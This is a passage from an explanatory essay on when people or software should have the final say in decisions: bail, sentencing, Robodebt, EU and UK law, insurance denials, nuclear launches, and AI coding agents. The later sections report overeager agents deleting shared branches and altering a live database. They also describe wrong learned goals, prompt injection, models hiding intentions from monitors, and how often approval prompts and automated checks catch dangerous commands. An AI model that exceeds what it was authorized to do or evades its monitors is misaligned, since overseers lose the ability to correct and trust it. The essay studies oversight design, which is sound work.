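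Albright's explanation is blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake. If a judge jails someone harmless, nobody can. Let *p* be the chance that a released defendant commits misconduct, *M* the blame the judge would then face, *d* the chance that cash bail keeps the defendant in jail, and *J* what it costs the judge to jail them. In this model the judge demands cash bail when

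*pM* > *dJ*

Suppose *p* is 20%, *d* is 50%, *M* is 5 and *J* is 1. The left side is 1 and the right side is 0.5, so the judge demands cash bail. If the state recommends release, the judge can say they followed the recommendation. If that lowers *M* to 2, the left side falls to 0.4 and the judge releases the same defendant without having changed their estimate of the risk.

Albright didn't observe blame directly, and some judges may simply have deferred to the legislature. But evidence from elections gives the blame explanation some support. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing reelection followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterward, and misconduct rates barely changed.

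The Kentucky judges kept their final authority, but the legislature gained influence by choosing the risk score cutoff for recommending lenient bail. Before the law, 32% of defendants got lenient bail, while the new recommendation covered 90% of defendants. A cutoff of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing, but the state recommended lenient bail for all scores below 14. A study of overrides alone would miss this influence because it would not detect judges who follow the recommendation to avoid blame.

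### Warnings to Chinese judges

In American courts that use risk scores, judges see the scores before they decide. Some Chinese courts also use software to check a judge's draft decision. The software compares the case with similar past cases and doesn't predict what the defendant will do.

A large enough difference from those cases triggers a warning. *人工智能辅助法官决策研究* (roughly, "AI assistance for judges' decisions") shows one way to calculate the difference. It trained a model on 460,486 published judgments to predict sentences, then looked for cases where the real sentence was unusually far from the prediction.

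The Diplomat (2019) reported that courts used such warnings mainly for criminal sentences, and that the warnings went automatically to the judge's superiors, who could then start supervising the judge. *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (Luo, 2026) reports that a draft can also trigger an alert by departing from administrative guidelines, and that some systems propose a correction. The judge has to justify the departure to the court's leaders before going ahead.

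Officially, the judge usually still has the final say. Papagianneas (2023), in *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice*, explains that reforms after 2014 ended the power of court leaders in China to sign off on judgments in cases they hadn't heard, and made judges responsible for their cases for life. But leaders can still supervise sensitive cases, including those that may conflict with earlier decisions of the same court or a higher one. They can ask the judge to report or reconsider, or send the case to a committee. Their advice isn't binding, and they are supposed to record it, but some researchers have found that they avoid doing so. Leaders also have a lot of influence over judges' careers.

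Judges who agree with the software don't have to explain why, just as the benefits caseworkers had to justify only their departures from a program's recommendation. Lifelong responsibility for their decisions may help judges resist pressure from superiors, but it also gives them a reason to stay close to the average.

The evidence on what the warnings do is mostly qualitative. Luo, drawing on fieldwork and official documents, reports that they discourage nuanced reasoning, and that some judges start from a recommended outcome and look for precedents to support it. Fan (2025), in *被敞视的法官* ("judges under constant view"), argues that digital monitoring pushes courts toward a merely formal uniformity. Papagianneas studied how courts designed these systems, not how judges use them. None of the three measured whether sentences became more consistent or fairer. The warnings may not be universal,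 since three Shanghai judges, Xiao, Ji and Niu, were still proposing them in 2024 as an improvement to software that finds similar cases, in *从经验理性到数字理性* ("from experiential to digital rationality").

More consistent sentences wouldn't necessarily be more just. If courts have always punished an offense too harshly, the software will flag judges who sentence fairly, not those who repeat the error.

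### Reasons and unequal treatment

Kosuke Imai, one of the Wisconsin researchers, said in a 2025 talk that people may want to hold "someone, rather than something, accountable", a common argument for leaving judges in charge. A judge can listen to the defendant and explain the decision, and a higher court can then examine the explanation.

This argument is stronger for sentencing than for bail. The mid-Atlantic city's bail judges had one legal aim, to prevent misconduct, and a program can try to predict misconduct. A sentencing judge may have several aims, such as punishing the offender and protecting the public, and must weigh them against each other. The Chinese legal scholar Wang Yijue (2025), in *论人工智能时代量刑规范化的实体进路* (on standardizing sentencing in the age of AI), warns that an accurately predicted sentence may still be unjust, and that software meant to assist judges may come to dominate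 them.

Critics of discretion reply that defendants also have a claim to equal treatment. The economists Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that one judge's decisions can vary from day to day. A study of nearly 50,000 Beijing judgments, *量刑自由裁量权的边界* ("Boundary of Discretion in Sentencing"), found that the identity of the judge explained 5% to 11% of the variation in sentences for five common crimes. Most judges stayed close to the norm, and a few accounted for the large departures.

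The argument from reasons also assumes that judges give reasons for their decisions. In the mid-Atlantic city, bail judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. They rarely asked the defendant anything. In Kentucky, it was enough for a judge to cite "flight risk". Judges could give fuller reasons in such hearings, but the courts would have to spend more time on them than they do now.

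Like judges, algorithms can treat people unequally. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* tested a bail algorithm on data from New York City. The algorithm recommended release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct, even though its training data didn't include race. Replacing judges with an algorithm doesn't guarantee equal treatment, but a court can test one algorithm more easily than the habits of dozens of judges.

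More rigorous review by appeal courts might also make sentences more uniform, as O'Hear argues in *Appellate Review of Sentences*. American appeal courts mostly defer to trial judges on sentencing. A person would still have to answer for each decision and explain it, but such review would take far more work than an automatic warning.

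## Laws that reserve the final decision for a person

Many laws on automated decisions let software decide but give the affected person a right to object. Like an appeal against a court sentence, this right corrects only the decisions that someone contests. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, showed how little it can protect people when a program makes hundreds of thousands of decisions.

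### How averaging created debts

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Under Robodebt, the Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had declared with the totals their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed and the recipient didn't explain why, software spread the employer's total evenly over the period the employer had named, often a full year, and treated the average as the person's actual income.

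Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and claims benefits for the next 13, correctly declaring no income. The software averages the year's earnings to $500 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, it calculates that the department overpaid $200 a fortnight, or $2,600 in total, although the student owes nothing. In the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023), the law professor Terry Carney says the department's own data showed that only 7% of recipients had stable earnings.

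The department had matched tax records before, but only to select files for staff to investigate. The Royal Commission's 2023 report on the scheme describes the change, and barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the report at length.

| | Earlier practice | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | About 20,000 files a year | 866,857 possible overpayments from the first three financial years |
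| Who investigated | A compliance officer | The recipient |
| Evidence of earnings | Pay details from the recipient or employer | The employer's total, averaged |
| If the recipient didn't reply | The officer required details from the employer | The software raised a debt |

The change in the last row did the most damage because it shifted the burden of proof to recipients. They had to disprove a debt with payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Officials left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online. In the 2015 trials, only about 40% of people made contact. Some had moved and never got the letter, and others confirmed that the yearly total was right without knowing that the software would average it. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404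 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system.

The software decided first and the recipient in effect checked its decision, with silence counting as agreement. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and announcing debts during the online phase. According to a whistleblower quoted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, staff weren't allowed to check the results against evidence that a person or employer had already sent in.

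But putting a staff member in charge of each debt would not have fixed the scheme. In 2015 the department ran a manual version, in which staff also relied on the employer's figure if nobody replied. A careful officer who followed that rule would have calculated the same false debt as the software.

### Why the right to object failed

People could appeal a debt to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could set it aside. But they first had to go through an internal review and work out what was wrong with a calculation that the debt notice didn't explain. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, reports that only one debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal, or about 400 of the 794,000 false debts.

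The tribunal rejected Robodebt's reasoning in 220 rulings. The department corrected the debts of the people who had won and kept averaging everyone else's income. It could have appealed to the tribunal's upper tier, but that would have made the rulings public. According to the Commission's report, as quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". When one recipient took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, so the court never ruled on averaging. A second case ended that November with a declaration that averaged income alone could not establish a debt.

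The tribunal's decisions were binding on the individual debts it reviewed, but it had no power over the rule that produced those debts. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. The government eventually refunded or canceled A$1.75 billion in debts for 526,000 people, and in June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Parliament consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. Under the framework, people would have a clear way to seek review, and algorithms would be published. Australia has adopted some of this. Carney writes that a new tribunal can refer systemic problems to ministers and department heads, and that the outcomes must be made public. From December 10, 2026, privacy policies must disclose when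 programs use personal data to make decisions that significantly affect people, but they don't have to explain how the programs work.

Australia still has no general law on government automation. In July the government said it would develop a framework (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*). In September an independent member of parliament introduced a bill to create a mandatory framework (Kate Chaney MP, 2026, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*). The bill would require human oversight and rights of review, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*.

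According to a critical opinion piece in The New Daily (2026), a human reviewer who disagrees with an assessment in some newer government systems can only order another one, and the software then decides again. If that is right, the reviewer can only advise, and the software has final authority even on appeal.

### Europe's rule against fully automated decisions

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company or agency can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes them, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest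 the result.

An organization can also avoid Article 22 by having a person take part in the decision. European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidance that a token gesture isn't enough, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied this idea to drivers Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had made the decisions, but the court found that the company had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic.

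The EU's highest court ruled on a harder case in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how the score was calculated. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decisions.

The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that, in practice, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The court reasoned that if only the bank's step counted, the woman could not get an explanation from either company, because the bank didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA would fall outside the rule.

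The judgment makes it harder to hide an automated decision behind a lender's formal approval, but it is difficult to measure whether a lender "draws strongly" on a score. If a bank's staff follow the score in 98% of cases, they may be approving whatever appears on the screen, or they may be examining each file and usually finding that the score is right. To tell which, a court would need to know what the staff do when the score is wrong.

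In February 2025 the same court made automated decisions easier to contest. A phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the program had used her data, and that a complex formula was not enough.

Lawmakers, by contrast, have been moving to allow more automated decisions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. Britain, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, has gone further. Since February 2026, its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has let organizations make most significant decisions automatically, with tighter limits only for sensitive data such as health records. Organizations must tell people about the decision and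 let them ask for a human to intervene. The act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, which writes the European authorities' test into law.

For most decisions, British law now relies on people to ask for a human after the software has decided. Robodebt's victims had a similar opportunity. The British rules should work better because organizations must tell people about the decision and how to contest it, but people still have to recognize a mistake and have the energy to pursue it.

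### The overseer in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the systems themselves. Article 14 applies to *high-risk* systems, which include many of those used for credit, hiring, public benefits, policing and courts. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
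- stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop it safely

A separate article requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. For systems that identify people from biometric data, such as facial images, two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

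Baum and Laux warn against treating Article 22 and Article 14 as the same requirement. Lawyers commonly read Article 22 as requiring a person to approve a decision before it takes effect, while Article 14 requires someone able and prepared to step in. An agency could satisfy Article 14 with trained staff who watch a benefits program and correct it when necessary. If the program still settles most claims without them, those decisions remain solely automated under Article 22.

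Article 14 describes the conditions a good overseer needs but doesn't set a minimum share of errors the overseer must catch. A company could provide the training, the stop button and the warning about automation bias, and still have an overseer who misses nearly every error.

Nobody knows how regulators will handle such a case, because the oversight duty does not apply yet. It was due to start in August 2026, but Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation moved the date to December 2, 2027 for systems in the act's list of high-risk uses, without changing the duty itself. High-risk AI built into regulated products has until August 2028, the year in which the act takes full effect, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than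 real" and argues that the EU mainly gave itself more time. Raposo thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, so critics of the delay also include people who want fewer rules.

### Insurers' software may approve but not deny

American health insurers often require approval before they pay for a treatment. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets them use AI in this process but forbids the AI to "deny, delay, or modify" care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues can make that decision, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history.

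Other states have followed with different wording. Texas bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make a denial "wholly or partly". Maryland's law resembles California's. Since January 2026, Nebraska has prohibited denials based solely on AI, which leaves more room for software to influence the result. Arizona's law, which took effect in mid-2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgment. None of these laws covers everyone in the state, because federal law exempts health plans that employers fund themselves from most state insurance rules. Those plans cover well over half of American workers who get insurance through their jobs.

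Medicare, the federal program for older people, began a trial with a similar division of labor in six states in January 2026. Contractors use AI to help screen requests for certain treatments, and a clinician must make any final decision to refuse payment. The contractors earn a share of the money that their refusals save.

These laws guard against wrong denials but do little about wrong approvals, which can expose patients to needless surgery and raise premiums for everyone else. In breast screening, a mistake that looks favorable to the patient can be the more dangerous one. In insurance, however, a doctor has already examined the patient and asked for the treatment, so an approval by the software matches the doctor's judgment. When the software would refuse, the law sends the disagreement to a second clinician, which puts human effort where it is most likely to change the result. This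 reasoning doesn't apply to Utah's prescription pilot, where the request comes from a patient and a doctor may not have looked at the case recently.

Approvals remain unchecked only when the doctor and the software make the same mistake, or when the doctor profits from the treatment. The insurer pays the bill, so it has its own reasons to look for these cases. It has much less reason to look for wrong denials, which is another argument for the law to concentrate on denials.

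Whether the clinician's review protects anyone depends on how long it takes. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had flagged treatments that didn't match a list of accepted diagnoses, and the doctors signed the denials in batches. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for routine claims and did not deny patients treatment, because it took place after they received care, but a denial could still leave a patient with the bill.

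A simple calculation shows why speed matters. Let *s* be what the insurer saves by a denial, *r* the chance that the denial survives review and appeal, and *K* the cost of the review. Seeking a denial pays if

*rs* > *K*

Suppose a careful ten-minute review costs an insurer $30 and two-thirds of proposed denials survive it. The insurer then has no financial reason to seek denials that save less than $45, so its software will approve those claims. A law that requires a real review therefore protects some patients whose cases no clinician ever sees. If the law requires only a signature, it protects almost nobody, because a 1.2-second review costs about six cents and almost any denial saves the insurer money.

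Appeals are a limited safeguard. KFF, a health policy research group, found that patients and doctors appealed about 12% of the denials of advance approval that private Medicare plans issued in 2023. The plans at least partly reversed about 82% of the appealed denials. People presumably appeal their strongest cases, so the other denials were probably wrong less often. But even if the rate among those were much lower, many patients must have accepted a denial that their insurer would have reversed.

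### Nuclear weapons

The case for reserving a decision for a person looks strongest when the act is catastrophic and irreversible. On November 16, 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement is a political commitment that does not define control or provide a way to verify it.

The next month, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The provision states a policy but sets no penalty for violating it. A 2023 bill would have gone further by denying funds for any launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but it did not pass.

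People who defend human control often cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. On September 26, 1983, he was on duty at a command center near Moscow when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. Ground radar never picked up any missiles, and investigators later attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

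Petrov could not launch anything. His job was to check the system's warnings and report them to the people who advised the Soviet leadership, so he was several steps away from the final decision. We can't know that a war would have followed if he had passed the warning on, but tension between the two countries was high, and his superiors would have had only minutes to decide.

He doubted the alarm because he expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles and knew engineers had rushed the satellite system into service. A rough calculation supports his doubt. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given night is 1 in 100,000, and the system always detects an attack but gives a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000. Over 100,000 nights there will be about 100 false alarms and one real attack, so an alarm has only about a 1% chance of being real.

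A program could do that calculation too, and designers could make it wait for radar to confirm an alarm. Petrov did better than the satellites because he used information they didn't have. This supports requiring independent evidence and time to consider it, and a human is only one way to get them. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that he had never been certain the alarm was false. He was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he thought that colleagues trained to obey orders would have raised the alarm. If he was right, another person in the same post with the same authority might have made the opposite decision.

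A stronger argument for human control holds even if people are no wiser than machines. If a launch needs both a machine's warning and a person's consent, a mistaken launch happens only when both fail. Let *f* be the chance that the machine wrongly reports an attack and *g* the chance that the person then agrees. The chance of a mistaken launch is *fg*, which can't exceed *f*. The drawback is that the person may also refuse to respond to a real attack. A country with missile submarines at sea can accept that risk more easily, because it can still retaliate hours later, whereas nobody can recall a missile launched by mistake.

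Two defense scholars, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued the opposite in a 2019 essay, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They feared that faster weapons would leave a president too little time to respond, and suggested an automated system that could order retaliation. The Soviet Union built a similar system, Perimeter, to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. By most accounts, Perimeter still left the last step to officers in a bunker.

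The formula also shows the limits of a promise of human control. If a president has six minutes and sees only a screen on which AI has already combined the evidence and labeled it an attack, *g* may be close to 1, even though the launch would still require a positive human action. The promise also doesn't protect against a person who starts a war without being prompted by a machine, since a US president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's approval.

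### Human review in name only

Ben Green, a researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, made the best-known case against relying on these rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies from around the world and found that they depended on people to recognize and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggested people usually can't do.

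Green also argues that such rules can do harm. Officials who want to use a dubious algorithm can answer critics by saying that a human makes the final decision. The public then accepts a system it might otherwise have rejected, and if something goes wrong, the blame falls on the caseworker who approved the decision. A rule against solely automated decisions even gives agencies a reason to add a human who does nothing, because the rule then no longer applies.

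Much of the evidence from other fields supports Green's first point. Most bail judges in the mid-Atlantic study did worse than the algorithm they overrode, and Nigerian health workers accepted good and bad suggestions at nearly the same rate. In experiments by Green and Yiling Chen (2021), seeing a risk score also led people to give more weight to reducing risk and less to other aims. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, adds that debates about oversight usually focus on the official using the system, but should also cover whether the person subject to the decision can understand and question it.

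However, the evidence doesn't show that oversight must fail. A tenth of those judges beat the algorithm, probably by using information it lacked. Physicians who got a reminder when they disagreed with an AI chose better among its suggestions. Defenders of human review can therefore reply that governments have asked for it without providing what it needs.

Reviewers need to know the subject well enough to reach an answer without the software, and to have access to evidence that the software didn't use. They also need enough time, which is simple to check. If an office gives each reviewer 200 files in an eight-hour day, the reviewer has less than two and a half minutes for each file.

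Reviewers also need the power to overrule the output without being punished. An office that requires written reasons only when reviewers disagree with the output could instead require them in a random sample of all cases, so that agreeing takes as much work on average as disagreeing.

Counting overrides is the most common form of audit, but the number is hard to interpret. A reviewer who overrides 1% of decisions may be inattentive, or the software may be right 99% of the time. An auditor can learn more by planting errors. If a reviewer approves 50 files that each contain a planted error, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the reviewer catches fewer than 6% of such errors. The test should also include sound decisions, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error. Someone also has to recheck a random sample of ordinary cases, because reviewers may work harder if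 they suspect a test.

Green accepts that some human oversight might work, but would require an agency to first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned oversight is effective. The public could then examine the case, and the agency could not go ahead without democratic approval. Defenders of oversight rules may object that this would delay useful systems and hold them to a standard that existing human decisions have never met. An agency could answer part of that objection by running the same tests on its current process.

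Green's approach has a clear advantage in a case like Robodebt. Better training, more time and audits of overrides would have helped staff catch duplicated earnings and missing payslips, but staff who caught every such error would still have been applying an unlawful rule. To stop averaging, someone with the power to reject the rule needed to examine it before the department used it on hundreds of thousands of people.

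## AI agents that may pursue the wrong goal

An AI agent may have learned a goal that its developers didn't intend. Like Robodebt's staff, it can then carry out every step competently and still do harm, and a more capable agent can do more harm.

One way a model can learn a wrong goal is through training on people's ratings. Developers commonly use this training to teach models to do good work, but it rewards whatever work people approve. If people don't check carefully, a model can learn to produce work that merely looks good. Accuracy tests may not reveal this, because the goal of winning approval and the goal of doing good work lead to the same answers whenever the graders know the right ones.

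So far, the case for giving either party the final say has depended mostly on which one makes fewer mistakes. But if an agent may have the wrong goal, that is a reason to give people the final say even when the agent's record is excellent. An agent with the final say judges people's objections by its own goal, so it will tend to reject the objections that would correct it. If people have the final say, they can stop the agent without having to persuade it first.

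### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a machine has a reason to let a person switch it off. In the model, the machine aims to do what is best for the person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the machine off. Switching off is worth 0 to the person, whoever does it.

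Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting alone is then worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If the machine waits and the person always judges correctly, only good actions go ahead, and waiting is worth 6. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

That is more than 2 as long as *e* is below 0.4, so the machine should defer even to someone who is wrong a third of the time.

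Now suppose the machine wrongly puts the chance of a good outcome at 0.95.

| Machine's estimate of a good outcome | Expected value of acting alone | Expected value of deferring | It defers if *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 − 10*e* | 0.4 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 − 10*e* | 0.05 |

In both rows, the machine defers only if the person's error rate is lower than the machine's estimate of its own chance of being wrong. With a person who errs 10% of the time, the overconfident machine calculates an expected value of 9 for acting and 8.5 for deferring, so it acts. If the true chance of a good outcome is 0.6, the expected values are actually 2 for acting and 5 for deferring. The machine makes the worse choice because it overestimates that chance, even though its calculation is correct.

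In the game, the machine defers because it may be wrong about what the person wants and the person's choice carries information about that, not because a rule requires it to obey. If the person pressed the switch at random, the machine would learn nothing by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't have a big red off switch for its passenger to press.

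Designers can't solve the problem by making a machine as unsure as possible about its goal, because it then can't tell which actions are useful. In simulations, more doubt gave the machine a stronger incentive to defer to humans but eventually made its work less valuable, and that value fell more steeply when the machine had more actions to choose from.

The original analysis also assumed particular patterns of belief and human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) called those assumptions unrealistic and extended the results to any pattern. A more basic assumption is that the machine is trying to serve the person. The game explains why a machine would accept correction when it is unsure of the right goal, but that reason does not apply if it has settled on the wrong one.

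### When disobedience helps

An obedient machine carries out every mistake in its orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a machine that instead uses a person's orders to estimate what that person cares about. The machine then does whatever is best according to that estimate, even if the latest order was different.

The best machine always obeys a person who never errs, but when the person sometimes errs, a machine that occasionally disobeys can do better. This advantage is eventually largest with people who make the most mistakes, although the machine learns from them more slowly because their orders are less informative.

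These results assume that the machine has the right model of human preferences. Suppose a program books travel and assumes that people care only about price and time. A customer who is afraid of flying tells it to book a train that is slower and more expensive than the flight. No weighting of price and time explains that order, so the program treats it as a mistake and books the flight. More orders won't correct this, because the program has no way to represent the fear.

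When Milli and colleagues removed things the person cared about from the machine's model, the machine disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant considerations to the model was much safer. The machine became more obedient and still did better than one that always obeyed.

They also tested a way for the machine to detect a bad model. The machine obeys the first ten orders while checking whether its model can explain each one. If the model often can't, it is probably missing something, so the machine keeps obeying. This helped machines with incomplete models and didn't hurt the others. The paper concludes that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should "err on the side of obedience" for now.

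### Approval prompts

Developers of AI agents have mostly relied on a simpler safeguard, which is to make the agent wait for the user's approval before certain actions. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was originally set to ask before it ran a command or changed a file. OpenAI's Codex worked freely inside a *sandbox*, a restricted part of the computer, and asked before doing anything outside it.

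Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes mistakes that such prompts should catch. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. Another tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic calls these agents overeager because they understood the task but went beyond what the user had authorized. It listed a model with "a goal of its own" as a separate danger, one it said it wasn't seeing in practice at the time. These incidents are evidence of a milder problem than a wrong goal, but blocking the action is the right response to both.

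Users rarely block anything. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), they approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it had reported earlier. A high rate could just mean that most commands are harmless, so the company tested attention directly. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous would run if they approved it. Anthropic then ran its automated check on the same commands. The published counts imply this breakdown:

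| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

People caught 13.6% of the commands and the automated check caught 89%. If either could have blocked a command, the pair would have caught 89.6%, so the people added almost nothing. This was mainly because they caught so few commands, and their catch rate fell with repetition, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Shared errors mattered less. People and the check both missed about 110 of the same commands, close to the 100 expected by chance.

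The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product. But the gap is so large that a moderate improvement in attention wouldn't close it. If one prompt in 1,000 were for a dangerous command, people who caught 13.6% of those commands would stop about one for every 7,400 prompts they read.

Evidence from real use also favors the automated check over manual approval. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety system had flagged and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker because users had chosen their own settings and an AI model graded the harm.

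### Letting another AI approve the action

In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. OpenAI had released a similar option in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how such a check works with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The agent took 9,280 inside the sandbox. A separate AI reviewed the other 720, approved 713 and rejected seven. After those rejections, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Under manual approval, the user would have had to decide on all 720 requests.

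OpenAI's reviewer rejected 90.3% of overeager actions in a synthetic test. An early version of Anthropic's check did worse on 52 overeager actions from real sessions, missing 17% of them. It also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. With so few overeager actions tested, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but overestimated what the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" a set of code changes doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. The travel program also misjudged what its customer wanted, but it did so by overruling the customer too quickly rather than by assuming consent.

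Anthropic's check reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decision. The check was worse at catching overeager actions when it also read the explanations and the results of earlier commands. Everett and colleagues similarly found that a medical AI that saw a doctor's diagnosis tended to repeat it.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepted that constant prompts don't keep people safe, but noted that the automated check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He was more worried about attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads, which can also give an agent the wrong goal. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against recent Claude models with the check on. Willison wanted more independent confirmation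 and preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could do serious damage.

Automated review may also miss a wrong goal that an agent and its checker both learned in training, since each company uses its own models to check its own agents. Trębacz and colleagues warn that OpenAI's system isn't a defense against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, and that other kinds of monitoring have to address that risk.

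### Agents that wear down their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. Users have to work on their own task while judging a fast stream of plans, commands and explanations. They tire and start to approve by habit, much as drivers stop watching an automated car that rarely fails. Because the agent does the work, they also lose the knowledge they need to spot its mistakes.

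The paper describes a possible feedback loop. If developers treat careless approvals as a sign of success, training will favor confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which will lead to more careless approvals. Human oversight would then help create a wrong goal instead of catching it. Mitchell and colleagues argue a position and don't measure this loop. The earlier research they draw on often concerned other technologies or simpler uses of AI.

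Besides planted errors, the proposed remedies include having users record their own decision before they see the agent's and letting them review related changes together. Organizations could also rotate reviewers and have them practice without AI.

Anthropic's figures give some support to reviewing larger pieces of work. Users reject only 3% of individual requests but 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts. They may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they evidently read them. Reviewing a plan is a limited safeguard, though, because the agent may not follow it.

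*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a less gloomy picture of experienced users. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action in advance to stepping in when they saw a reason to. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, so the figures show that people were paying some attention, but not that they would catch a dangerous command.

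The agent also stopped itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. An unsure machine in the off-switch game would also behave this way. However, Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the view that better training will make human oversight unnecessary. They argue that such training often relies on human ratings, and that people tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when these make them less critical. Developers would need an independent measure of how carefully the raters had checked the answers.

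### A checker that prefers its own work

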